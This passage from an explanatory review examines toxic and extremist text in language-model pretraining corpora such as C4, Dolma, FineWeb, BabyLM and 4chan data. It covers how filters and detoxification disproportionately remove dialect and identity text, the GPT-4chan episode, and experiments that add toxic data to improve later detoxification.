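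The model predicted tweets in African American English less well than white-aligned tweets even before this extra filtering, and the filtering widened the gap. Before it, the average loss (the penalty for each token) was 5.53 on the African American English tweets and 4.77 on the white-aligned ones. Because the loss is a logarithm, a difference of 0.76 means that the model gave the typical token in the African American English tweets less than half the probability it gave the typical token in the white-aligned tweets.

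Perspective's errors accounted for some of the filtered model's remaining measured toxicity. Among outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent of those from the most strictly filtered model contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1 percent of those from the unfiltered model. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32 percent to be false alarms and 34 percent unclear. Human raters agreed that filtering made the output less toxic. But when the prompts were tweets, they found similar toxicity for African American English and white-aligned English, while Perspective gave toxicity probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14, respectively.

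Detoxifying a model after pretraining does similar harm. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. With PPLM, the classifier-based steering method that Gehman and colleagues had tested, perplexity rose to 2.1 times its original level on white-aligned tweets and 4.3 times on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

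Another method, GeDi, steers the model with a second, smaller language model. Xu and colleagues gradually increased the steering strength and compared tweets in African American English with white-aligned versions of the same tweets. Perplexity on the African American English versions was about 3 times that on the white-aligned versions before steering, and almost 400 times at the strongest setting. Few developers would accept a model steered that strongly, but the gap also grew at weaker settings. In a small test with 100 prompts, crowd workers found that all the detoxified models were more likely to go off topic when the prompt was in African American English.

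Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labeled comments used to teach the methods what is toxic. In those comments, identity terms and dialect are associated with abuse, as they are for Perspective. That explanation doesn't directly apply to C4, because its blocklist uses no such labels. Neither study compared models trained with and without the blocklist, so its effect on T5 can only be inferred from the text it removed.

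### Why developers still filter

Filtering has clear benefits. In Mendu and colleagues' samples, harmful sexual pages made up 2.2 percent of Common Crawl but only 0.5 percent of C4. Toxic pages make up 0.6 percent of C4, compared with 4.3 percent of GPT-2's corpus. Without a prompt, Welbl and colleagues' model trained on C4 without further filtering had half GPT-2's toxicity probability, though with prompts the two were nearly equal. These gaps can't be attributed entirely to the blocklist, because C4 differs from the other corpora in many other ways. The blocklist also seems to have done little to reduce the share of hate speech as Mendu and colleagues define it, which was 0.2 percent in Common Crawl and 0.3 percent in C4.

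A blocklist also takes little compute, because a computer can search billions of pages for a few hundred words without running a classifier. It is easy to check, and the same list gives the same result every time, which was not true of Perspective. A developer with more web text than the model can use may not mind losing some harmless pages. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and identified eight strategies for filtering harmful text, so word lists are now one option among several.

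*Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch language model whose developer dropped every document that contained a listed word, even if the word was ambiguous. "Zak", for example, can be an insult but also means "bag". The developer, who was continuing the pretraining of an existing model, openly put the quality of the Dutch text ahead of keeping all of it. For later versions, the developer planned to refine the list and add other measures, such as a classifier.

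### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested C4's blocklist and three other pretraining filters: a list of slurs, a toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers during use. The test sentences came from about 100,000 Common Crawl pages and mentioned people's gender or region of origin.

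| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

C4's blocklist and the guardrails also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The blocklist flagged 61.4 percent of mentions of women and 47.3 percent of mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups lose text twice, once before training and again when people use the model. The table supports this for the blocklist and guardrails but not for the other three filters, which flagged mentions of transgender people no more often than mentions of cisgender people. But the classifiers weren't consistently fairer. Dolma's classifier flagged 50.9 percent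 of mentions of people questioning their gender, more than twice its rate for men.

These percentages are useful mainly for comparing groups, because they do not measure how much of the web's text about each group a filter would remove. Stranisci and colleagues describe the test sentences as ones that at least one filter had already flagged. If that were true of every sentence, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100 percent, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77. The rates also depend on what kind of text the sentences came from. The blocklist flagged 99.3 percent of Central American mentions while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1 percent, which would make sense if most of those sentences came from sexual advertisements.

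Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of those flagged by a filter, including a description of a story's lesbian and drag queen characters. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not an overall error rate. The students also judged single sentences, while C4's rule deletes the whole page.

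### Filters that judge intent

Mendu and colleagues designed a classifier, HarmFormer, to avoid the clinic-page error. It sorts pages into safe, topical and toxic. A topical page, such as a suicide prevention guide, discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, and developers can keep the page. They trained HarmFormer to reproduce labels that GPT-4 Omni had assigned to web pages.

| Type of toxic page | Precision | Recall |
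|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| All types | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Precision is the share of flagged pages that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic pages that the classifier catches. HarmFormer would probably keep the Ostley clinic's page, but it misses more than half of the pages that promote hate or violence, so the polite essay has a good chance of surviving too. Many of its false alarms are pages that only report hateful incidents, such as the resident's complaint. The precision and recall figures measure agreement with GPT-4 Omni, which found only 61 percent of the hateful and violent pages that human experts had identified.

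The filter for Common Corpus, a large collection of public domain text, deletes very little. Much of the collection consists of books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries, where word lists do badly. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, found that one common insult for women always referred to female dogs or other animals in a set of old newspapers. They trained a classifier, Celadon, to score each text from 0 to 3 for violence and for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. The total determines what happens next:

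- Texts with a total of up to 3, and no single score of 3, stay as they are.
- Texts with a total of 4 to 6, or a single score of 3 and nothing else, receive a content warning written by a language model.
- Texts with a total of 7 or more go to a language model that rewrites them without the toxic content.

The polite essay about Ostley clearly expresses a prejudice but does not call for action, so it would score 2 for origin and stay unchanged. A text that openly promotes hatred of Ostleyans and also calls for violence against them would score 3 in two categories, for a total of 6, but would receive only a warning because rewriting requires points in at least three categories. Arnett and colleagues chose lenient thresholds on purpose because they have little text to spare and want to preserve its historical character. They accept that developers working with web text have enough of it to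 delete everything toxic.

Other developers also prefer to label or rewrite text. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, marks pages from suspected adult sites and lets users decide whether to remove them, mainly because the list of sites contains false positives. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that rephrasing harmful text and adding context greatly reduced the harmful content in its data.

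This does not show that newer filters treat groups more equally. Keeping a page avoids the loss that Dodge and colleagues measured, but a language model that rewrites the page could still turn African American English into standard English. Mendu and colleagues and Arnett and colleagues did not compare their filters' decisions across groups or dialects, and neither team trained a model on the filtered text to see the effect. Dodge and colleagues found a shortage of African American English in C4, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that the dialect is still often underrepresented and misrepresented in modern open corpora. The paper tests 16 newer language, toxicity and quality filters as possible causes.

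## Dolma, FineWeb and BabyLM: abusive text in current open corpora

Developers who want a filtered corpus newer than C4 can download Dolma or FineWeb, which are much larger, or BabyLM, a small corpus that resembles what a child hears and reads. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found abusive text in all three. Only the BabyLM audit tested how this text affects a model, by retraining one without the toxic sentences.

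### Three definitions and four classifiers

Dolma is an English corpus of about 3 trillion tokens. The Allen Institute for AI compiled it for the OLMo models that preceded Olmo 3, largely from common sources such as Common Crawl and C4. Nikolaev and Mattheis drew a random sample of 200,000 Dolma documents and had language models decide which ones were extremist. The answer depends on what counts as extremism, so they tried three definitions:

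- The British government's definition covers promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, overturn liberal democracy, or make it easier for others to do so.
- J. M. Berger, a researcher on extremism, defines it as the belief that a group's success or survival always requires hostile action against outsiders. The hostile action can be anything from verbal attacks to genocide.
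- Alex Schmid, a terrorism researcher, lists typical traits of the political fringe, such as intolerance, contempt for democracy and a readiness to use violence.

A post claiming that Carwick can survive only by driving out the Ostleyans clearly fits Berger's definition. Whether it fits Schmid's depends on how political the rest of the post is.

Four open models, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, each answered yes or no for every document and every definition. The researchers also used a combined prompt to ask whether a document met any of the three definitions. A consistent model should flag more documents with the combined prompt than with any single definition, including nearly all those it flagged before. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then rechecked all the flagged documents against the combined definition. The table shows how many documents each model flagged, with the number GPT-4o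 mini confirmed in brackets.

| Model | UK definition | Berger | Schmid | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 587 (225) | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 519 (221) | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 315 (195) | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 | 195 (150) | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 390 (217) |

Llama 3.3 failed the consistency check because it flagged fewer documents with the combined prompt than with Berger's definition alone. GPT-4o mini also rejected most of the documents Llama flagged. With the UK definition, GPT-4o mini confirmed 38 percent of the documents Llama flagged and 77 percent of those Gemma flagged.

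For the same sample, the highest count of flagged documents is seven times the lowest. After the recheck, the highest is less than twice the lowest. An unchecked count from one model therefore reflects the model's strictness more than the corpus's content. The recheck is also limited, because GPT-4o mini is another language model and may make some of the same mistakes as the first models.

### What the expert read

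For each definition, Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, then read ten texts that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed.

| Mattheis's judgment | UK definition | Berger | Schmid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| News report | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Violent or highly partisan, but not extremist | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
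| Unclear without local context | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only a third of the texts were extremist, although two language models had both labelled all of them extremist. Just over half were either extremist or hate speech. Of the ten extremist texts, nine were right-wing and one was left-wing. Two of the right-wing texts openly called for violence. None of the ten was jihadist, possibly because strict rules push platforms to remove jihadist material before anyone can scrape it.

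Berger's definition, which is about hostility between groups, identified most of the hate speech. The UK definition identified none in this small sample. A developer who used the UK definition to clean a corpus might therefore leave in text that attacks Muslims or Jews but promotes no wider political programme.

One of the two "other" texts was harmless. The second presented extreme ideas as normal, and Nikolaev and Mattheis note that people often write such texts carefully enough to avoid breaking any rules. Filters have trouble catching the polite essay about Ostleyans for the same reason.

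Several texts were conversations between multiple people, but they had no breaks between posts and looked like the work of one author. A model that trains on such a text receives an insult and the reply objecting to it as one continuous passage.

### From 200,000 documents to 5 billion

Nikolaev and Mattheis call their result a lower bound because they checked the flagged documents but not the rejected ones. If Gemma 4 missed an extremist text at the first stage, no later stage could recover it. Checking a small sample of the rejected documents would not have helped much. If the model had missed 100 extremist texts, a random sample of 1,000 from the nearly 200,000 rejected documents would contain an average of about 0.5 of them.

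Gemma 4 appears to have missed some documents. The table of counts shows that, with the combined prompt, GPT-4o mini confirmed 280 of the documents Llama flagged but only 217 of those Gemma flagged, so Gemma did not flag at least 63 documents that passed the recheck.

The researchers assumed that about half the confirmed documents really contained extremism or hate speech, as in Mattheis's sample, and put the number at roughly 100. They then scaled this up to the parts of Dolma that are not computer code, which hold about 5 billion documents:

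100 / 200,000 = 1 / 2,000

5,000,000,000 / 2,000 = 2,500,000

They allowed for a tenfold overcount, which would still leave 250,000 documents, so they write of "hundreds of thousands".

The starting figure of 100 is reasonable. Half of the 150 documents confirmed with Gemma 4 and the UK definition is 75, and half of the 217 confirmed with the combined prompt is about 108. The one-half share is the least certain part of the estimate because it rests on one person's judgment of 30 texts. With 16 out of 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 70 percent, but even the low end would change the total by much less than a factor of ten.

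The total would be lower without hate speech. If only a third of the confirmed documents are extremist, as Mattheis found, the same calculation gives between 1.25 and 1.8 million extremist documents, or 125,000 to 180,000 after the tenfold allowance. The audit is also a poor measure of hate speech, because the models were used to detect extremism, which doesn't include ordinary insults aimed at a group.

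The researchers did not count the harmless documents about each group, so the audit does not show how strongly Dolma associates any one group with abuse. They also did not test whether OLMo models repeat any of this material. They argue that even a little extremist content could reach users because models can memorise text word for word. They leave open whether developers should delete such content or keep it with added context. Dolma 3, the later version used to train Olmo 3, has different filters, so the audit's rate may not apply to it.

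### Which sites the texts came from

Nikolaev and Mattheis looked up the source of each text that Mattheis had judged extremist or hateful, and every one came from a different site, so blocking a few notorious sites would probably not remove most of this material. The sites included white nationalist blogs and personal blogs about conspiracy theories, but also a traditionalist Catholic media platform, an Israeli news site, a satirical encyclopedia and an archive of email newsletters. Another was an investigative archive of leaked chats from extremist communities, which exposes what extremists write but also puts it on the open web, where crawlers can copy it.

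The most obviously extremist sites had only one document each in the sample. Blocking those sites would leave the other documents, some of which were user comments on message boards and information sites.

The researchers also searched for documents from KiwiFarms, a forum known for coordinated harassment, and found five. Scaled to the full corpus, that would be about 125,000. Five documents are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the pages may be harmless, but a simple blocklist could have excluded the site.

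Comments are harder to deal with because they often appear on sites that no developer would want to block. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) detected comments on 3.4 percent of sampled Common Crawl pages. They found that most comment text survives extraction, but only a small share of the pages passes every filter into the final corpus.

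### Searching FineWeb

FineWeb, which the AI company Hugging Face filtered from Common Crawl, has almost as high a share of harmful pages as the unfiltered crawl. Mendu and colleagues put the share at 3.9 percent for FineWeb, compared with 4.1 percent for Common Crawl and 2.1 percent for C4. Those figures include sexual content and promotion of illegal activities as well as hate.

Like the Dolma audit, that estimate comes from a sample, which works well for measuring an overall rate but can miss a rare phrase. If a slogan against Ostleyans appeared in 10,000 of Dolma's 5 billion documents, a sample of 200,000 documents would include 0.4 of them on average, so an auditor would probably not see the slogan.

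Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search index of all the German, French, Italian and Swiss German text in a filtered version of FineWeb-2, about 1.5 terabytes. FineWeb-2 is the multilingual version of FineWeb, and the SwissAI project had filtered it to train its own language model. Like the index at the back of a book, the search index lists every document in which each word occurs. Most searches took a fraction of a second.

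To try it out, they searched for terms from Weaponized Word, a dictionary of slurs and other offensive language. On average, a German term or phrase matched 7,590 documents, a French one 7,607 and an Italian one 5,887. The real numbers may be a good deal higher, because Elasticsearch, the search software they used, stops counting at 10,000 matches by default, and none of the averages exceeds that limit.

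These are counts of words, and many matches have nothing to do with hatred. The top results for a rude German way of saying "shut up" included a page of translations, a joke encyclopedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it, none of which attacked a group. The software can also search for misspellings, which helps find slurs that people disguise to get past moderators but also matches unrelated words with similar spellings.

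Users can also search the index for whole sentences, so they could find explicit bias that contains no offensive words. A search for "Ostleyans are thieves" that allows one extra word in the middle would also return denials, as with the Reddit word vectors. When the researchers searched part of FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, for the false claim that vaccines cause autism, the top results included pages that rejected it.

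An index therefore complements a sample, which gives a rate, by finding particular passages that a person or a classifier can then assess in context. Altemir Marinas and colleagues did not carry out that assessment, so their results do not show how much of the filtered corpus is abusive.

### Swearing and slurs in a corpus for "babies"

BabyLM is an annual competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by age 13. The organisers provide a corpus, though entrants may use their own. In the 2026 version, the main sources are recordings of adults speaking to children (28.4 million words), children's stories (25.5 million), film subtitles (21.8 million) and a simplified Wikipedia (15.3 million). Most of the rest is everyday conversation, and very little of the corpus resembles the comment threads in Dolma.

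The BabyLM corpus was more toxic than the text used to train BERT, an influential Google model from 2018. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) compared the 2023 version of the corpus with a reconstruction of BERT's training data, which consisted of Wikipedia and books. They labelled each sentence with Detoxify and a separate hate speech classifier.

| Corpus | Toxic sentences | Hate speech |
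|---|---|---|
| BabyLM | 3.12% | 0.55% |
| BERT (reconstructed) | 0.95% | 0.34% |

Toxic sentences are more than three times as common in BabyLM as in BERT's corpus, but BERT's corpus is about thirty times as large. Based on the average sentence length in each corpus, BabyLM would contain roughly 200,000 toxic sentences and BERT's corpus more than a million.

The BabyLM sentences were so simple that the researchers wondered whether the classifiers were too sensitive. They read 200 flagged sentences and found that the vast majority were toxic, with slurs or very aggressive language. However, one of their three examples only has someone not wanting to look like "morons". Detoxify is sensitive to swearing, and film dialogue contains more of it than encyclopedias, so part of the gap probably reflects the difference between speech and formal writing. The gap in hate speech is much smaller.

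The two classifiers often disagreed. Together they flagged 3.39 percent of the BabyLM sentences. Their separate rates add up to 3.67 percent, so both flagged the same 0.28 percent, about half of the sentences flagged as hate speech. The toxicity classifier did not flag the other half. Some of those sentences may be hostile claims in mild language, and others are probably errors by one of the classifiers.

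BabyLM also contains very little text about some groups. About 7,000 of its words, or 0.007 percent, related to Muslims, a quarter of the share in BERT's corpus. With so few mentions, a few hostile film scenes could noticeably affect what a model learns about Muslims. Sentences about LGBTQ+ topics were more negative in BabyLM than in BERT's corpus.

### What the models produced

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' call for papers, reports that models trained on the BabyLM corpus can produce toxic text and hate speech. It attributes this finding to *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025), in which small models held conversations with a larger "teacher" model. According to the organisers, the abusive output made these conversations hard to sustain.

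This is weak evidence about how often it happens. Salhan and colleagues were trying to make the replies more coherent, so they mainly measured qualities such as grammar, cohesion and repetition. They report no toxicity rate to compare with GPT-2's. Many of the small models' replies also barely made sense. When asked what it liked to do in summer, one model complained about getting angry and then mentioned someone's mother.

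### Retraining without the toxic sentences

Trhlik and colleagues provide better evidence of what toxic text does to a model. Training BERT from scratch takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor, but their small BERT-like model takes about 30, so they could afford to train it again on several versions of the corpus:

- One version left out every sentence that either classifier had flagged.
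- In another, Llama 3.3 rewrote those sentences to remove the toxicity without changing the meaning. The researchers dropped the few sentences it could not fix.
- A control version left out the same number of sentences, chosen from the non-toxic ones.

The bias tests used two collections of sentence pairs. In a pair, for example, one sentence calls a man from Ostley a thief and the other says the same of a man from Carwick. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotypical sentence, so 50 means no overall preference.

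Leaving out the toxic sentences clearly reduced the bias score and made the model slightly worse at grammar and general knowledge. The control version lost about as much ability, but its bias fell less, so the reduction came from removing toxic text in particular and not just from shrinking the corpus. Gehman et al. and Welbl et al. had already shown that toxic training text makes a model's output more toxic. This experiment connects toxic training text to stereotypes as well, including in sentences that contain no abuse.

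Rewriting the sentences reduced bias only a little, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that Llama may have introduced its own biases. The instruction to keep the meaning may also explain the small reduction. If a film character curses while calling all Ostleyans thieves, a faithful rewrite without the cursing still links Ostleyans with theft.

The results come from a very small model that fills in missing words and does not write long passages, and the tests may not predict how a model behaves in use. Trhlik and colleagues repeated a related experiment on gender balance with different random starting points and got similar results each time. They recommend using small models to find promising methods, which developers would then need to confirm on larger ones.

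### The cleaned corpus

The competition's organisers responded by releasing three detoxified versions of the corpus for 2026, one with 10 million words, one with 100 million words, and one with 100 million words plus images. They say they followed Trhlik and colleagues' procedure but do not say whether they deleted the toxic sentences or had a model rewrite them. This matters because only deletion clearly reduced bias.

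Because Detoxify gives the word "gay" high scores, deletion could also have removed harmless sentences about gay people. LGBTQ+ terms made up only 0.017 percent of the 2023 corpus to begin with. Comparing how often each group is mentioned before and after cleaning would show whether this happened.

Entrants can still download the earlier versions, so anyone can train the same model on the old and new corpora and compare the results, at a cost a university group can afford.

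### Corpora that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training data for their main chatbots, so outside researchers cannot draw a random sample from it, search it for a slogan or retrain the models without certain sentences.

Nikolaev and Mattheis think it highly probable that most general-purpose models have trained on documents that are also in Dolma, since many developers use the same public sources. That is a reasonable guess about individual documents, but the rate of one in 2,000 may not apply to a private corpus, because a company may filter more strictly, buy text from publishers or repeat some sources many times.

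Many companies let people download their models but don't release the training data. Altemir Marinas and colleagues point out that an audit would be most useful in these cases. A company can block abusive answers from a chatbot it runs itself, but not from a model that people run on their own computers. Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the models used to screen Dolma for extremism, are all available to download without their training corpora.

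## 4chan posts: GPT-4chan and the experiments that add toxic text on purpose

The BabyLM experiment removed toxic sentences from a corpus. Other researchers have instead trained models on extra toxic text from 4chan's politics board. In 2022, one of them fine-tuned a model, GPT-4chan, on the board's posts and let it post there without telling anyone. In 2025, researchers at Harvard mixed 4chan posts into a pretraining corpus. Their base models became more toxic, but the toxicity was easier to suppress afterwards, so filtering toxic text before training may be a mistake in some cases.

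### 134 million posts from one board

Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, published 134.5 million posts from about 3.4 million threads on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, or /pol/. The posts date from June 2016 to November 2019. 4chan permanently deletes threads about a week after they drop off the board, so the researchers' program checked the board every five minutes and copied each thread once it was no longer active. The program failed to retrieve about 6 percent of threads, apparently because moderators had removed them for breaking the rules, so the dataset probably lacks some material that was too extreme even for /pol/.

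The researchers used Perspective to score the toxicity of every post that contained text. Scores exceeded 0.5 for 37 percent of posts, compared with 4.3 percent of documents in WebText and 0.6 percent of pages in C4. The comparison is rough because a post is much shorter than a web page.

Nearly two thirds of the posts did not count as toxic, but some of these may still be hostile. The board's users have their own slang, including coded antisemitic terms, and they put triple brackets around a word as an antisemitic signal. Perspective was trained mainly on ordinary comment sections, so it may well miss such codes.

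When Papasavva and colleagues sorted the board's posts into topics, slurs for Jewish and Black people were among the most prominent words. "Jews" appeared in 963,398 posts, more than any other name except "Trump" and "US". Each post in the dataset comes with its toxicity scores and a list of the names it mentions, so anyone could calculate the PMI between mentions of a group and toxicity, but they did not report it.

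### A bot among the posters

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes YouTube videos, used the dataset to fine-tune GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and called the result GPT-4chan. According to The Gradient (2022), he then had bots post its output on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. The bots made more than 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 within 24 hours, which was about 13 percent of the board's average daily volume in the 2016–2019 dataset. They confused many users at first, but posted so often that people soon worked out what was happening.

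On 3 June 2022, Kilcher revealed the project in a video. He also released the model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download, and set up a website where anyone could try it. In the model's documentation, *gpt-4chan*, he warned that it would very likely produce racist, sexist and antisemitic output. He strongly advised against deploying it unless its behaviour was well understood and its use was strictly limited. Hugging Face first restricted access and then removed the model, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and some shared copies elsewhere.

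Kilcher said that GPT-4chan captured the board's offensiveness and nihilism very well. His description fits Wald and Pfahler's results with models fine-tuned on Reddit, but it is weaker evidence because he did not publish the model's toxicity rates before and after fine-tuning.

He did publish results on a range of standard tests, and the TruthfulQA result attracted a lot of attention. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception, and GPT-4chan scored slightly higher on it than GPT-J and GPT-3. Fortune (2022) reported his claim, based on this result, that fine-tuning on 4chan had produced a "more truthful model".

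The Gradient explained why this means little. On the multiple-choice version, all three models scored worse than random guessing because they had learned the misconceptions. Suppose guessing would score 25 percent and a model scores 20. If fine-tuning makes the model forget some of what it learned, its answers become more random and its score rises towards 25 without it learning any new facts. The Gradient suggested that fine-tuning on random strings would raise the score even more.

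In the version with written answers, an answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so an irrelevant reply can pass. A version of GPT-3 grades these answers, and it was probably not trained on anything resembling 4chan posts. Kilcher later said he had meant to expose the benchmark's flaws, but The Gradient found no earlier statement in which he interpreted the result that way. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) says he presented himself as a kind of red-teamer, someone who deliberately provokes bad output to find a system's weaknesses.

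### What the critics objected to

Most of the criticism was about how Kilcher had used and released the model. The AI Incident Database quotes Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, who saw nothing wrong with training a model on 4chan and testing it, but objected to making it freely available. Later that month, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by early July. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but called the undisclosed posting irresponsible.

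Kilcher described the project as a prank. He argued that users of /pol/ expect both bots and foul language, and asked his critics for a concrete example of harm that existing models could not also have caused. GPT-J and the dataset were already public, so someone else could have built the same model, but the release saved them the work. As The Gradient pointed out, the absence of documented harm a few days after a release proves very little, and Kilcher could have given the model only to researchers who asked for it.

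### What a model loses when developers filter

If toxic text helps a model to recognise abuse, filtering it out makes the model worse at that task. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 (without its blocklist) and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include web pages, books, academic papers and computer code.

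For most of the toxicity experiments, the researchers scored every document with Perspective and removed those above a threshold. They also trained a model on an "inverse" version of C4, with the least toxic documents removed. They filtered another version with C4's original blocklist, which allows a direct comparison between models trained with and without it.

They tested how often each model produced toxic text in response to three sets of prompts: toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic prompts from the same dataset, and prompts about gender, race and religion. To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model to identify hateful or offensive text and scored it on four test sets. The table shows the average percentage change compared with a model trained on unfiltered C4.

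| Version of C4 | Share of data kept | Change in toxic output | Change in recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents removed | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Scores above 0.9 removed | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Scores above 0.7 removed | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Scores above 0.5 removed | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 removed | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Blocklist applied | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

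Filtering reduced the models' toxic output much more than their ability to recognise toxic text. With a threshold of 0.5, toxic output fell by about a third and recognition by less than 2 percent. Recognition fell further at 0.3, mostly because of lower scores on two test sets of hate speech designed to be difficult for classifiers. On the harder of these, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the scores on the other two test sets fell by less than two points. Most versions of the data were used to train only one of the 28 models, so some of the smallest differences could be due to chance.

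The blocklist removed about as much data as the 0.5 threshold and weakened recognition by the same amount, but it reduced toxic output less. However, this comparison favours the threshold because Perspective both filtered the data and scored the output.

The experiment's closest measure of abuse of groups is its prompts about gender, race and religion. The share of toxic continuations fell from 3.9 percent without filtering to 1.2 percent with the strictest filter.

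Filtering also affected abilities unrelated to toxicity. With the 0.3 threshold, average performance on question answering fell by 2.7 percent. The smaller amount of training data doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the inverse version also had less data and improved by 1.7 percent. Some toxic documents may be useful for training. The books in the Pile were unusually toxic and sexually explicit, but a quality classifier rated them highly. Removing them reduced toxic output by 6.2 percent and recognition of toxicity by 1.3 percent. Removing the Pile's "social" section, which includes chat logs, film subtitles and posts from a technology news site, changed toxic output by only 0.4 percent, though that section made up 1 percent of the data.

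Longpre and colleagues concluded that the right filter depends on what a model is for. A developer who wants a model to detect abuse might even remove the least toxic text. The researchers did not test detoxifying a model after pretraining.

### Entangled features

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that a model trained on very little toxic text would be hard to detoxify, because of how models represent concepts internally.

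As a model processes text, it turns each token into a list of numbers called activations. A concept, or feature, often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and the further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Models usually have more features to represent than dimensions to put them in, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues defined the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

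Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Each v is a feature's direction, scaled to a length of 1, so the product is the cosine similarity described earlier for word vectors. The formula ignores the sign because two opposite directions are just as entangled as two identical ones.

Suppose a model has only two dimensions to represent three features: toxicity, mentions of the fictional town of Ostley, and sport. If the directions for toxicity and Ostley are 20 degrees apart, their cosine similarity is 0.94. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 9.4 units away from Ostley, so the detoxified model may avoid mentioning the town at all. If the directions are 80 degrees apart, the same push moves the activations only 1.7 units away from Ostley.

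There is a limit to how well a model can separate all its features. With N features in M dimensions, the most entangled feature has a value of at least

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) M)]

For three features in two dimensions, this is 0.5, which the model achieves by spacing the directions evenly, 60 degrees apart. One feature can have a lower value only if others have higher ones.

Li and colleagues first tested the idea on tiny models with four dimensions, trained on artificial sequences from three sources. This gave 12 features and a limit of 0.43. They made one source rarer than the others, varied its share of the data, and trained ten models for each share. When the source was very rare, its features were more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell towards the others' average as the source's share increased. Toxic text is rare in C4, so by analogy, a model trained on C4 might represent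 toxicity in a direction that overlaps heavily with those of harmless concepts.

### Adding 4chan to C4

To test this on a real language model, Li and colleagues used Olmo-1B, an early open model with about one billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added enough 4chan posts to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the data. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random starting points.

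Because the amount of C4 text stayed the same, a loss of clean text cannot explain the results. But the corpus grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall. The researchers compared general knowledge at equal token counts using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Accuracy was 31.2 percent without 4chan text, 32.8 percent with 20 percent 4chan text and 31.4 percent with 25 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so all three models showed little general knowledge.

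Li and colleagues describe 4chan as almost completely toxic, but Perspective classifies only 37 percent of the posts in the /pol/ dataset as toxic. If toxicity rates for posts and web pages were comparable, a mixture with 10 percent 4chan text would be about 4 percent toxic, close to WebText's rate.

### How well the models represented toxicity

The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, components that pass information between tokens. Olmo-1B has 384 heads. For each head, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only the head's activations to predict whether a text is toxic. They used 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset about 13 minority groups, with toxicity labels from human raters. They trained each probe on four fifths of the statements and tested it on the rest.

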